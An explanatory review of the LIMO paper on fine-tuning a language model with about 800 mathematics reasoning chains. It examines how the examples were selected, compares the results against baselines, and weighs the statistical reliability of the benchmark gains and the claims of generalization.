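# LIMO ("Less Is More for Reasoning"): 817 training examples and the claim that reasoning is already in the model

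## The claim that a few examples are enough

LIMO ("Less Is More for Reasoning") is the name of a language model for competition mathematics and of the 2025 paper that introduced it. Ye, Huang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) made the model by further training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with long written solutions. The model's score on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. From this they concluded that a model with enough prior knowledge needs only a few good demonstrations to reason well.

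The paper has two versions, with different training data and scores. The figures above come from the February version, which also reported 94.8% on MATH500, a test of 500 mostly easier competition problems. For the July version, the authors selected a new training set of 800 examples with a different procedure, and reported 63.3% on AIME24 and 95.6% on MATH500. According to GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code repository, the group announced on 8 July 2025 that the COLM conference had accepted the paper, and released the new data and model on 30 July.

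### How a reasoning model comes about

Training a large language model begins with pretraining. This stage adjusts the model's parameters to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, over trillions of tokens of text. Most of the model's knowledge, including its knowledge of mathematics, comes from this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of objective but trains on questions paired with answers for the model to reproduce. For a question q and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which makes each token of the given answer more probable. The objective does not measure whether the answer is right, so the results depend on the examples.

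Each LIMO example consists of a question, a reasoning chain and a final answer. A reasoning chain is the text a model writes before its final answer. In the models discussed here, it can run to thousands of words and includes checks, doubts, abandoned attempts and fresh starts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no written solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such training run in full. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. In mathematics, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, with a further reward for correct formatting. Each attempt was then given a weight, calculated by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and formatting plays no part. Each correct attempt then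 gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the model shifts towards the kind of text that led to correct answers. If all 16 fail, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question. The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. Trained this way without any SFT beforehand, DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME24.

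A model can learn from good reasoning chains that another model has written, using plain SFT. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model trains on text from a stronger teacher. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples while building its main reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and used them to fine-tune several smaller models. One of these was Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained model from which LIMO's starting model was made. LIMO is largely distillation too, with about a thousandth as many examples. Its chains came mostly from DeepSeek-R1 and similar models, and in the February version partly from people.

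AIME24 consists of the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of the score. MATH500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition questions. The usual score on both is pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right in one attempt, often averaged over several attempts to reduce the effect of luck.

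### What the paper argued against

In early 2025, researchers typically used tens or hundreds of thousands of examples to teach a model mathematics by SFT. Ye and colleagues traced this practice to the beliefs that a skill as complex as reasoning takes extensive demonstration and that SFT mostly makes a model memorize. If SFT does produce memorization, training on 817 examples should barely help a model solve any other problems.

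LIMO cited *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), among others, for the charge that SFT leads to memorization. That study compared SFT and RL on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles both text and images. One task was a card game in which the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. Starting from the same checkpoint and with equal computation, RL raised the success rate on the text version of the game from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. The gap was far wider in a navigation task, where the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". RL raised the accuracy of single steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

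These effects are large, but they support a narrower claim than the study's title. Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but they mainly measure how much scores fall when a rule changes. A model trained at length on a single rule may have learned that rule too firmly without storing any particular example. The tasks were also very different from LIMO's, with no corpus of long and varied reasoning chains to imitate. SFT was useful even in these experiments, since every run that applied RL directly to the untuned model failed because the model's rambling answers provided no useful reward signal.

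Later work has shifted attention from the training method to the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, accepts that RL generalizes better but tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also notes that SFT on distilled solutions can match or beat RL in some settings. On that view, a finding about SFT on one narrow rule does not settle what SFT on well-chosen reasoning chains can do, so LIMO's claim could still be right, though this does not prove it.

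### The LIMO hypothesis

Ye and colleagues thought that two recent changes had made large fine-tuning sets unnecessary for reasoning. Pretraining now included far more mathematics. By their count, Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, about twice the entire training data of Llama 2. Models had also begun to write long reasoning chains, which gave them room to work through a problem. The paper calls the resulting conclusion the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, or LIMO hypothesis.

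1. The knowledge that the problems require is already in the model's parameters, from pretraining.
2. A few reasoning chains of the right quality, which break a hard problem into explicit and logical steps, show the model how to use that knowledge. The authors call such examples "cognitive templates".
3. The model has room to write long chains of its own before it answers. The authors call this room a "cognitive workspace".
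4. So the number of examples needed before complex reasoning appears, which they call the "elicitation threshold", depends on the model's knowledge and on the quality of the examples, and not on how hard the task is.

Each step of the argument can be tested. Prior knowledge would not explain the gain if a model with little mathematics in its pretraining gained as much from the same 817 examples, and it would not be enough if a model rich in mathematics still needed tens of thousands. The claim about the quality of the chains would be weakened if careless or incorrect solutions of the same length trained a model just as well, or if 800 problems picked at random did. The claim that the model needs a workspace would fail if the gains survived a tight limit on the length of its output. The conclusion would fail if harder problems required more examples even when the model demonstrably knew the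 mathematics involved.

The appeal to knowledge risks being circular. Nobody has an independent measure of whether a model's knowledge of a field is complete, so a defender can blame any failure on missing knowledge and take any success as proof that the knowledge was there. The February version left identifying the minimum knowledge required to future work. Until someone can specify that minimum in advance, the hypothesis is easier to test by comparing models than as a claim about a single model.

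The hypothesis is that training on a few examples elicits reasoning, meaning that it brings out something the model can already do but seldom does, rather than teaching it something it could not do. Giving the starting model many attempts at a problem can partly show which has happened. If it sometimes solves the problem, then training that makes it succeed regularly has made good solutions more frequent, and need not have created the ability to find them. If it never succeeds in any number of attempts, teaching becomes the better explanation. LIMO's starting model already solved about one in six AIME24 problems, so it had some of this ability before the training.

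DeepSeek's researchers, using a different approach, similarly conclude in *DeepSeek-R1* that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". They attribute this to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text, and the written-out reasoning that comes with it. This supports the first step of the LIMO argument but also makes it somewhat less clear, since a model trained on many worked solutions has learned ways of reasoning along with the facts.

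### The training behind the 817 examples

"A few examples are enough" can mean that the last step of training needs few examples, or that a reasoning model needs little training overall. LIMO's experiments test only the first claim. Both the starting model and the teachers had already been through very large training runs, which are described in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and DeepSeek's paper on R1.

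| Training | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting model: pretraining | 18 trillion tokens |
| Starting model: SFT | over 1 million examples, two passes |
| Starting model: preference training | about 150,000 pairs of good and bad answers, then RL |
| DeepSeek-R1: pretraining of its base model | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| R1-Zero: RL | 10,400 steps of 512 attempted solutions |
| DeepSeek-R1: SFT | about 800,000 examples |
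| LIMO: SFT | 817 examples (February version), 800 (July version) |

The million examples matter most for interpreting the result. They included step-by-step mathematical solutions from a wide range of sources, which the Qwen team had filtered for quality, and 70,000 further queries for logical reasoning. The preference pairs also covered mathematics, and even the pretraining text contained synthetic mathematics written by earlier Qwen models. LIMO's starting model had therefore already had a good deal of training in solving problems step by step. It had probably had little training on very long solutions, since *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the model's output limit as 8,192 tokens, while LIMO's training chains in the July version could approach 16,384. A cautious description is that 817 examples turned a model that could write short solutions into one that writes long ones and checks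 them.

On the teacher's side, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which amounts to about 5.3 million attempted solutions. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero, R1 and their data took 147,000 hours of processor time, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour, excluding the base model's pretraining. The habits that LIMO's examples display took a long time to appear in R1-Zero's output. The word "wait", a common sign that a model is about to reconsider, was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent only after step 8,000. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes discovering how to reason, which takes massive RL computation, from passing the result on to other models, which SFT can do with little computation.

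Ye and colleagues replied to this in the February version. They regard reinforcement learning as one way of searching for good reasoning chains. Their hypothesis requires only that such chains exist and that a few of them suffice, wherever they come from, so a chain written by a mathematician should work as well as one from DeepSeek-R1. The reply is sound as far as it goes, because the hypothesis is about what the student model needs, not what it took to produce the teacher. But it rules out reading the hypothesis as a claim that reasoning takes little effort to produce from scratch. Someone had to search for the chains, and most of the ones in LIMO came from searches that others had run.

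### Predecessors and successors

The "less is more" idea comes from work on conversation. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and responses, 750 of them from online forums and similar sites and most of the rest written by the researchers. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and on the whole preferred them to those of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues explained this with the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people. Pengfei Liu co-wrote both *LIMA* and *LIMO*.

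LIMO applies the explanation to a harder case. A judge may prefer an answer for its tone and layout, but an AIME answer is either right or wrong, so a change of style can improve the score only by leading to correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning is "superficial" in the LIMA sense. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what fine-tuning changes is a narrow set of stylistic words, but reports evidence that reasoning ability may go deeper.

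LIMO's training set is also larger than the number 817 suggests. LIMA's whole training set came to about 750,000 tokens. If LIMO's chains were as long as the average mathematical solution in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, 6,094 tokens, then 817 of them would hold about five million. That is still tiny next to a set of 800,000 examples.

The s1 project, also from early 2025, similarly fine-tuned a model on 1,000 reasoning examples. The LIMO group later applied the idea to other kinds of training. LIMR used 1,389 selected problems for reinforcement learning, where the model has to find the solutions itself, and LIMI used 78 examples for agent tasks, where a model carries out work over many steps.

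## How the examples were chosen, and whether the choice mattered

Under the LIMO hypothesis, the result depends on the quality of the examples, so how Ye and colleagues chose them is part of the claim. Only the July paper gives exact selection thresholds.

### From tens of millions of problems to 800

The July selection had five steps.

1. The authors collected tens of millions of candidate problems from existing sets, including NuminaMath and MATH.
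2. They removed every problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, solved within four attempts.
3. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 32 attempts at each remaining problem and kept those it solved one to three times. This left 2,125 problems.
4. Three reasoning models wrote solutions. The authors scored each solution with a formula and kept the best-scoring one for each problem.
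5. They ranked the 2,125 pairs of problem and solution by that score and took the top 800.

The model in the third step is Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so it has the same pretraining as LIMO's starting model. The problems it occasionally solves probably use mathematics that can be learned from that pretraining, as the hypothesis requires.

A count of successes in 32 attempts is a noisy measure of difficulty. In the usual model, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies to repeated sampling, the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The probability of exactly k successes is C(32, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)³²⁻ᵏ, where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. For a problem with a true success rate of 5%, the probabilities of one, two and three successes are 0.326, 0.266 and 0.140,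 so it passes the one-to-three-success filter about 73% of the time. A problem with a success rate of 20% passes about 9% of the time, and one with a rate of 50% almost never passes.

The filter thus strongly favours hard problems, but how many easier ones pass depends on how common they are. If the candidates included ten problems with a 20% success rate for every one with a 5% rate, the easier problems would make up more than half of those that passed. A problem can also get a low count because its reference answer is wrong and the model happens to reproduce it once or twice.

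The February procedure had the same outline as July's but vaguer thresholds. Ye and colleagues discarded problems that the small model solved "in a few attempts". They kept those on which stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, stayed below an unstated success rate, and then sampled for variety of topic and difficulty. The solutions came from more kinds of source than in July. Some were official or written by human experts, and others came from DeepSeek-R1, its distilled 32B model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its fine-tuned variants. After removing solutions with wrong answers, Ye and colleagues read through the rest together and settled on three marks of a good one: more detail where the reasoning is difficult, explanations that build up gradually, and very frequent verification. They then used rules and a language model to help choose a solution for each problem, but the description is not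 detailed enough for anyone to repeat the selection.

Training on the July set was ordinary supervised fine-tuning of all the model's parameters, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The model saw each of the 800 distinct examples 15 times. That makes 12,000 reasoning chains, counting repeats, in just under 200 updates.

### Counting words in a reasoning chain

The July formula for scoring solutions gives 30% of the weight to length, 20% to words that signal checking (such as "verify"), 25% to tentative words (such as "perhaps"), and 25% to connectives (such as "therefore"). It divides the three word counts by the length of the text, so a long solution doesn't score higher on them just by having more words.

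None of the formula's four parts measures whether a step follows from the one before or whether a check would catch a mistake. The formula measures surface features of the reasoning chain, so it measures the "cognitive template" only if those features correlate with it.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated them in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned LIMO's starting model on 4,618 correct chains from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, and then on copies they had damaged in various ways. The averages below cover four mathematics tests, including AIME24 and MATH500.

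| Training chains | Average score | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Intact | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| Chains with wrong final answers instead | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% | 26.7% |

Removing words such as "wait" reduced the average gain by about a third, while shuffling the steps eliminated it. The model trained on chains with 67% of their steps deleted used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as much text, yet its average score was lower. Because its output was longer and about five times as dense in these keywords, it would probably have done well under a formula like LIMO's.

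Adding the surface features to ordinary solutions does not help much either. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on 256 recent competition problems. It scored 17.1% after training on 20 chains from QwQ-32B-Preview and 19.3% after training on 50. A much larger mathematics model that does not write long chains scored 11.7%. They also had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write solutions and edit them to include checks, reflection or a failed first attempt. Training on 4,953 of these edited solutions gave scores between 11.1% and 12.4%, about the same as training on the unedited ones.

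Du and colleagues also asked people with experience of mathematics competitions to write out solutions to the same 50 problems, in four successive versions. One version had section headings such as "But wait..." to mark an obstacle. The models trained on these solutions scored between 3.9% and 5.5%. The human solutions averaged about 2,700 to 3,200 tokens and the 50 QwQ chains about 3,400, so length does not explain the low scores. The researchers suggest that people write up a solution after finding it, and so tend to put conclusions before the steps that led to them. They still expect that better human-written examples could work. Their result counts against the argument in LIMO's February version that a good chain should work wherever it comes from. If careful human solutions don't work as well as a model's rambling ones, "quality" has to mean something narrower than clear and correct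 explanation.

Word counts might still help to choose among chains that reasoning models wrote unprompted. In such text, a "wait" usually introduces a real second look at the problem, which the edited solutions lacked. But one direct test found no benefit from ranking these chains. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored a large pool of reasoning examples for structure, then compared training on the best 15,607 with training on 15,607 drawn at random. The selected set had an average structure score of 0.836 and the random set 0.587, but the trained models scored 69.5 and 69.0. The researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than two points. Their scoring method was not LIMO's, and ranking may matter more with 800 examples than with 15,000. But LIMO's July version also gives little sign that the examples below the cut were poor, since adding lower-ranked ones, up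 to a total of 2,000, raised the scores further.

The weight on length has better support. In an experiment on the July LIMO problems in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), training on the longest chains improved results, though these chains contained more redundant or noisy steps than those picked by a more refined method. But in *Logics-STEM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 200,000 examples selected by length alone did better on AIME24 and AIME25 and significantly worse on MATH500 and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

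### The authors' tests of solutions and problems

Ye and colleagues tested whether their choices mattered in two experiments, each with training sets of 500 problems. The first varied the quality of the solutions. For the February version, they sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels. Level 5 solutions were well organized, fully explained and thoroughly checked, while level 1 solutions mostly listed basic steps. The model trained on level 5 beat the one trained on level 1 by about 15 percentage points on AIME24 and 12 on MATH500, and the models trained on levels 2 to 4 scored in order between them.

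The lengths of the models' answers suggest a simpler explanation for much of this gap.

| Level of training solutions | Average length of the trained model's answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 230 tokens |
| 2 | 445 tokens |
| 3 | 4,956 tokens |
| 4 | 4,727 tokens |
| 5 | 5,290 tokens |

Training on levels 1 and 2 taught the model to give short answers, while training on levels 3 to 5 taught it to write long reasoning chains. The 15-point gap is therefore between two kinds of answer, and fits the hypothesis's claim about room to think at least as well as its claim about quality. Comparing levels 3, 4 and 5 is a fairer test of quality because their answers are similar in length, but LIMO describes those differences without giving figures. The levels may also differ in who wrote the solutions, since LIMO drew them from both people and models without balancing the sources. The July version assigned the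 levels with the scoring formula, so the experiment tests the formula, but length is still part of what it measures.

In the second experiment, the problems varied and DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. There were three sets of 500 problems, each drawn at random: one from the two easiest of the five levels in MATH, one from the three harder levels, and one from past AIME contests. The model trained on past AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME24, about 16 points above the weakest of the three models, and 91.2% on MATH500.

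This is evidence that harder problems make better training examples, but DeepSeek-R1 also writes longer solutions to harder problems, so difficulty and length again rise together. The sets also come from different sources, and past AIME problems resemble the AIME24 test more closely than MATH problems do, which may account for part of the 16 points. This resemblance cannot explain the good score on MATH500, because the MATH sets are closer to that test.

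The same experiment gives a baseline for the whole selection procedure. The February LIMO model scored 40.6 points higher on AIME24 than the starting model. Training on 500 past AIME problems, drawn at random and paired with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, produced 35 of those points. Searching tens of millions of candidates, reading solutions and using 317 more examples together added 5.6 points, or fewer than two problems out of 30. The July model scored higher, but the random set still accounts for three quarters of its gain. Even the weakest set roughly doubled the starting model's score, to about 35%.

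Even a random draw from the AIME is selective, because the contest's organizers chose the problems for difficulty and originality. Selection seems to matter more when the pool is more mixed. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports results from the s1 project, which chose 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and diversity. Google's Gemini model had written the reasoning chains for the whole pool. A model trained on a thousand random examples scored 36.7% on AIME24 and was clearly weaker than the one trained on the selected thousand. The researchers conclude that combining all three criteria is key when examples are few. Training on the full pool also gave a strong model but took much more computation. It is unclear whether that model was better than the one trained on the selected thousand, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from 13 points worse to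 20 points better. On a test this small, differences of several points are hard to tell from chance.

### LIMO's data against barely filtered data

Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, compared LIMO's examples with 1,000 mathematics examples drawn at random from OpenThoughts, a public collection of more than a million reasoning chains. They required only that the text contain "final answer" and the usual formatting for one, and did not check whether the answers were right. QwQ-32B had written the chains, with 16 samples per question, so the collection was also less varied than LIMO's. Huang and Guo fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set with the same settings.

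They were mainly interested in adding descriptions of invented characters, or "personas", to the problems. The comparison relevant to LIMO used no personas in either training or testing.

| Test | LIMO's examples | 1,000 OpenThoughts examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 61.0% | 63.7% |
| AIME25 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| GPQA | 53.5% | 66.7% |

The barely filtered OpenThoughts examples did better than LIMO's on every test. The gap widened with personas in both training and testing. The best combination for OpenThoughts reached 76.7% on AIME24 and 70.0% on AIME25, against 63.3% and 53.3% for LIMO's best. These scores are the highest of 16 combinations for each dataset, so they are partly due to luck.

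With weaker models, the order often reversed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.8% on MATH500 after training on LIMO's examples and 37.0% after training on OpenThoughts examples, though the OpenThoughts examples gave slightly better results on both AIME tests. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did better with LIMO's examples on all four tests. Huang and Guo conclude that curated data helps weaker models on easy questions, while loosely filtered data helps capable models on hard ones.

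The smallest Qwen model they tested, Qwen2.5-3B, fell to 1.0% on MATH500 after training on the OpenThoughts examples, against 44.6% with LIMO's. But when the researchers trained it on the same 1,000 solutions with personas attached to the problems, and tested it without them, it scored between 62% and 65%, so the training had evidently not removed its ability to do mathematics. More likely, the model trained on plain problems learned to answer them in a long style that it was too small to carry through, and the model trained with personas avoided this because the test problems did not match its training format. If so, the reversal has more to do with the length and style of the reasoning chains than with how carefully anyone chose them.

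LIMO's 30-point lead over OpenThoughts on AIME24, in the results without personas for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, is not reliable evidence that LIMO's examples are better. The four scores in the OpenThoughts row (56.67%, 40.00%, 90.00% and 50.00%) are the same as those Huang and Guo give elsewhere for that model before any of their training. The row probably reflects a copying error or a run in which the training had no effect.

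The main comparison also has weaknesses. The two datasets had different teachers, so QwQ-32B's chains may simply have suited the student better. The AIME24 gap of 2.7 points is less than one problem, and the AIME25 gap is three problems. Huang and Guo report using a single run per problem for the 32B models, but on 30 problems that can only produce multiples of 3.33 points, so the scores of 61.00% and 63.67% must come from a procedure they do not describe.

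The larger gap on GPQA may be due more to Huang and Guo's retraining of LIMO than to the data. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the February LIMO model scored 66.7% on GPQA and 94.8% on MATH500, the same as Huang and Guo's OpenThoughts model. It is safer to conclude that 1,000 loosely filtered chains from a strong reasoning model can match LIMO's on this starting model, which still counts against the claim that careful selection was essential. Ye and colleagues had attributed the weaker results of a model trained on 114,000 OpenThoughts examples to "unfocused problem selection". That explanation looks doubtful, because Huang and Guo's sample came from a larger release by the same project and was no more focused.

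Huang and Guo also report that 15,000 OpenThoughts examples gave worse results than 1,000, but this comparison cannot show that the additional data did any harm, because their stated recipe also changes the amount of repetition. The recipe is 240 updates of 48 examples for every model, or 11,520 examples in all, so a model would see each of the 1,000 examples more than eleven times but would not get through the 15,000 even once.

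## What the benchmark gains and generalization claims show

Ye and colleagues conclude from LIMO's scores that a few hundred good examples beat a hundred thousand ordinary ones, and that the gains extend well beyond the kind of problem in the training set. Both conclusions depend on what they compared LIMO with. They used ten tests and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same starting model on two larger datasets. NuminaMath-100k is a random sample of 100,000 school and competition problems with short worked solutions. OpenThoughts-114k contains 114,000 problems with reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1.

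| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Fine-tuned on NuminaMath-100k | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% | 32.3% |
| Fine-tuned on OpenThoughts-114k | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% | 58.3% |
| LIMO, February version | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| LIMO, July version | 63.3% | 95.6% | 70.7% | 78.1% |

### The 40-point improvement

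The July abstract compares LIMO's AIME24 and MATH500 scores with 6.5% and 59.2% for "previous fine-tuned models". Both figures come from the authors' own NuminaMath fine-tune, which scored lower than the starting model on both tests. The fine-tuned model's GPQA score of 25.8% is about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

Ye and colleagues blame the decline on "uncurated reasoning chains". But NuminaMath's solutions are also shorter than LIMO's chains and lack their checks and restarts, so the comparison changes the kind of solution along with the number of examples. It shows that training this model on 800 long chains can give much better results than training it on 100,000 short solutions, but it doesn't test whether a small set of long chains beats a large one.

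LIMO did not surpass the best earlier result from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DeepSeek's distilled 32B model was already much stronger, scoring 72.6% on AIME24 according to *Light-R1* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2025). But that model was trained on 800,000 examples, far more than LIMO's 817.

The NuminaMath fine-tune is also the baseline for the claim about generalization. The February version reported a 40.5-point improvement "out of distribution", meaning on problems unlike the training data. That figure is LIMO's average over ten tests (72.8) minus the NuminaMath model's (32.3). But the paper itself classes three of the ten tests as in-domain: AIME24, MATH500 and AMC23 (problems from the American Mathematics Competitions). The July version calculates its 45.8-point improvement the same way.

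LIMO's February results are 22.9 points above the starting model's across all ten tests and 20.8 points above across the seven out-of-domain tests. The July gains are 28.2 and 26.7 points. LIMO's February lead over the NuminaMath model is still 38.3 points without the in-domain tests, so including them makes little difference. Most of the inflation in that lead comes from comparing LIMO with a model that fine-tuning had made worse.

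### The comparison with 114,000 examples

OpenThoughts-114k is a fairer comparison because its reasoning chains are long and come from DeepSeek-R1. In Ye and colleagues' tests, LIMO's February version beat a model trained on OpenThoughts-114k by 6.9 points on AIME24 and by 14.5 on average. But the OpenThoughts team had also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this dataset, and the model card, *OpenThinker-32B* (2025), reports much higher scores for their model. The team also tested LIMO's February model.

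| Test | OpenThoughts-114k fine-tune, trained and tested by Ye and colleagues | OpenThoughts-114k fine-tune, trained and tested by OpenThoughts | LIMO, tested by Ye and colleagues | LIMO, tested by OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 50.2% | 66.0% | 57.1% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 | 80.6% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 86.6% |
| GPQA | 42.9% | 61.6% | 66.7% | 58.1% |

The two groups report nearly the same AIME24 score for LIMO, which is good independent support for it, but they disagree about which model is better. In the OpenThoughts team's tests, its own model beat LIMO on all three of these benchmarks, on the first half of AIME25 (53.3% against 49.3%) and on a programming test (68.9% against 60.0%). The programming result is the least informative because OpenThoughts-114k includes 20,000 coding problems (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025, *Open Thoughts*).

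Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports that the OpenThoughts team averaged five runs on the AIME tests. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker2-32B* reports that its model scored 68.0% on AIME24 and 63.5% on GPQA in later testing, so the high scores were not a single lucky result.

Since both groups used the same starting model and dataset, the gap between 50.2% and 66.0% probably comes from how each group trained or tested its model. Ye and colleagues' other results support this explanation. Their OpenThoughts fine-tune scored 74.1% on problems from a Chinese mathematics league but only 39.0% on elementary mathematics, where the starting model scored 56.7%. A model that can solve the harder problems probably has the knowledge for the easier ones. It may have failed to stop generating text, or put its answers in a form that was graded as wrong.

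Differences in grading also explain most of the fall in LIMO's MATH500 score from 94.8% to 86.6%. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scores 88.0% on this test in Guha and colleagues' results, but 94.1% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Small differences between two models' scores are therefore meaningful only if the same group tested both.

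By the OpenThoughts team's figures, LIMO achieves about four fifths of the AIME24 gain of the model trained on 114,000 examples, with less than 1% as many examples. That is strikingly efficient, but the extra examples still helped.

### How precise the scores are

On a test as small as AIME24, chance has a large effect on the score of a single run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in a model's output. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1 across seeds and recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. Wen and colleagues saw differences of more than 3 points between repeated evaluations of the same model, even with 16 attempts per problem.

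Ye and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME24 problem at a temperature of 0.7 for the February version, and four at 0.6 for the July version. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. On the larger tests, they used a single answer per problem, with the model always choosing the most probable next token.

In *MathArena*, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) estimate a score's uncertainty by treating each answer as an independent trial with success rate p. The variance of a score over N answers is then p(1 − p)/N. February's 480 answers give a standard error of 2.3 points, and July's 120 give 4.4. At LIMO's accuracy, a single run of 30 answers would have a standard error of about 9 points.

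LIMO's February gain of 40.6 points over the starting model is far too large to be sampling noise. The 6.2-point difference between LIMO's two versions could be noise, since its standard error is about 5 points, so AIME24 alone cannot establish that the July data was better. The standard error formula somewhat overstates the noise from repeating a test, because a model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. But it does not account for the possibility that 30 problems from one year's contest may not represent competition mathematics in general, however many times a model attempts them.

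The July paper also appears to reuse the February baselines. Four attempts at each of 30 problems can't produce a score of 16.5%, because 19 correct answers out of 120 is 15.8% and 20 is 16.7%. With 16 attempts, 79 correct answers out of 480 rounds to 16.5%. This doesn't matter for a gap of more than 40 points, but it means the models in the July comparison were not all sampled the same way.

LIMO's long answers sometimes ended in repeated text. When this happened in the February evaluation, Ye and colleagues extracted the most likely final answer from the text. This may have favoured LIMO, since a stricter grader could count some of these answers as failures. The effect on AIME24 was probably small, because the OpenThoughts team measured LIMO's score at 56.7% using separate software.

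### What counted as out-of-domain

The seven out-of-domain tests differ from the training problems in source, language or subject. Ye and colleagues built the four Chinese-language tests themselves.

| Test | Content | Starting model | LIMO, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems | 45.3% | 67.6% |
| CHMath | 2024 Chinese High School Mathematics League | 27.3% | 84.2% |
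| Gaokao | 2024 Chinese college entrance exam | 72.1% | 91.1% |
| Kaoyan | Chinese graduate school entrance exams | 48.2% | 83.9% |
| GradeSchool | Elementary mathematics in Chinese | 56.7% | 76.2% |
| Minerva | Undergraduate science and mathematics | 41.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 48.0% | 70.7% |

OlympiadBench is hardly outside the domain. LIMO's problems came partly from NuminaMath, which includes problems up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

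The Chinese tests also cover mathematics, so they differ only in language. The February paper justified the label by noting that its training data contained no Chinese problems. The July candidate pool did include exercises and exam papers from Chinese schools and universities, though the paper does not say whether any were selected. The starting model was also already proficient in Chinese, since Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Good results on these tests suggest that long reasoning learned mostly or entirely in English carries over to another language in which the model is already proficient. The largest gain, 56.9 points, is on CHMath, which, like the AIME, is a contest for strong secondary-school students.

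Minerva and GPQA differ most from LIMO's training data, because they require knowledge of science that mathematics problems don't supply. LIMO gained least on Minerva, 11 points. The gain on GPQA is larger but less certain. Ye and colleagues measured 66.7% for the February model and the OpenThoughts team 58.1%, while Huang and Guo's retrained version reached only 53.5%. All three results are above the starting model's 48%, so some transfer to science is likely, though its size is unclear. In *Light-R1*, Wen and colleagues also raised the same starting model's GPQA score, from 48.8% to 64.3%, by training it on 76,000 mathematics problems, but the score fell to 60.6% after further training on 3,000 especially hard ones.

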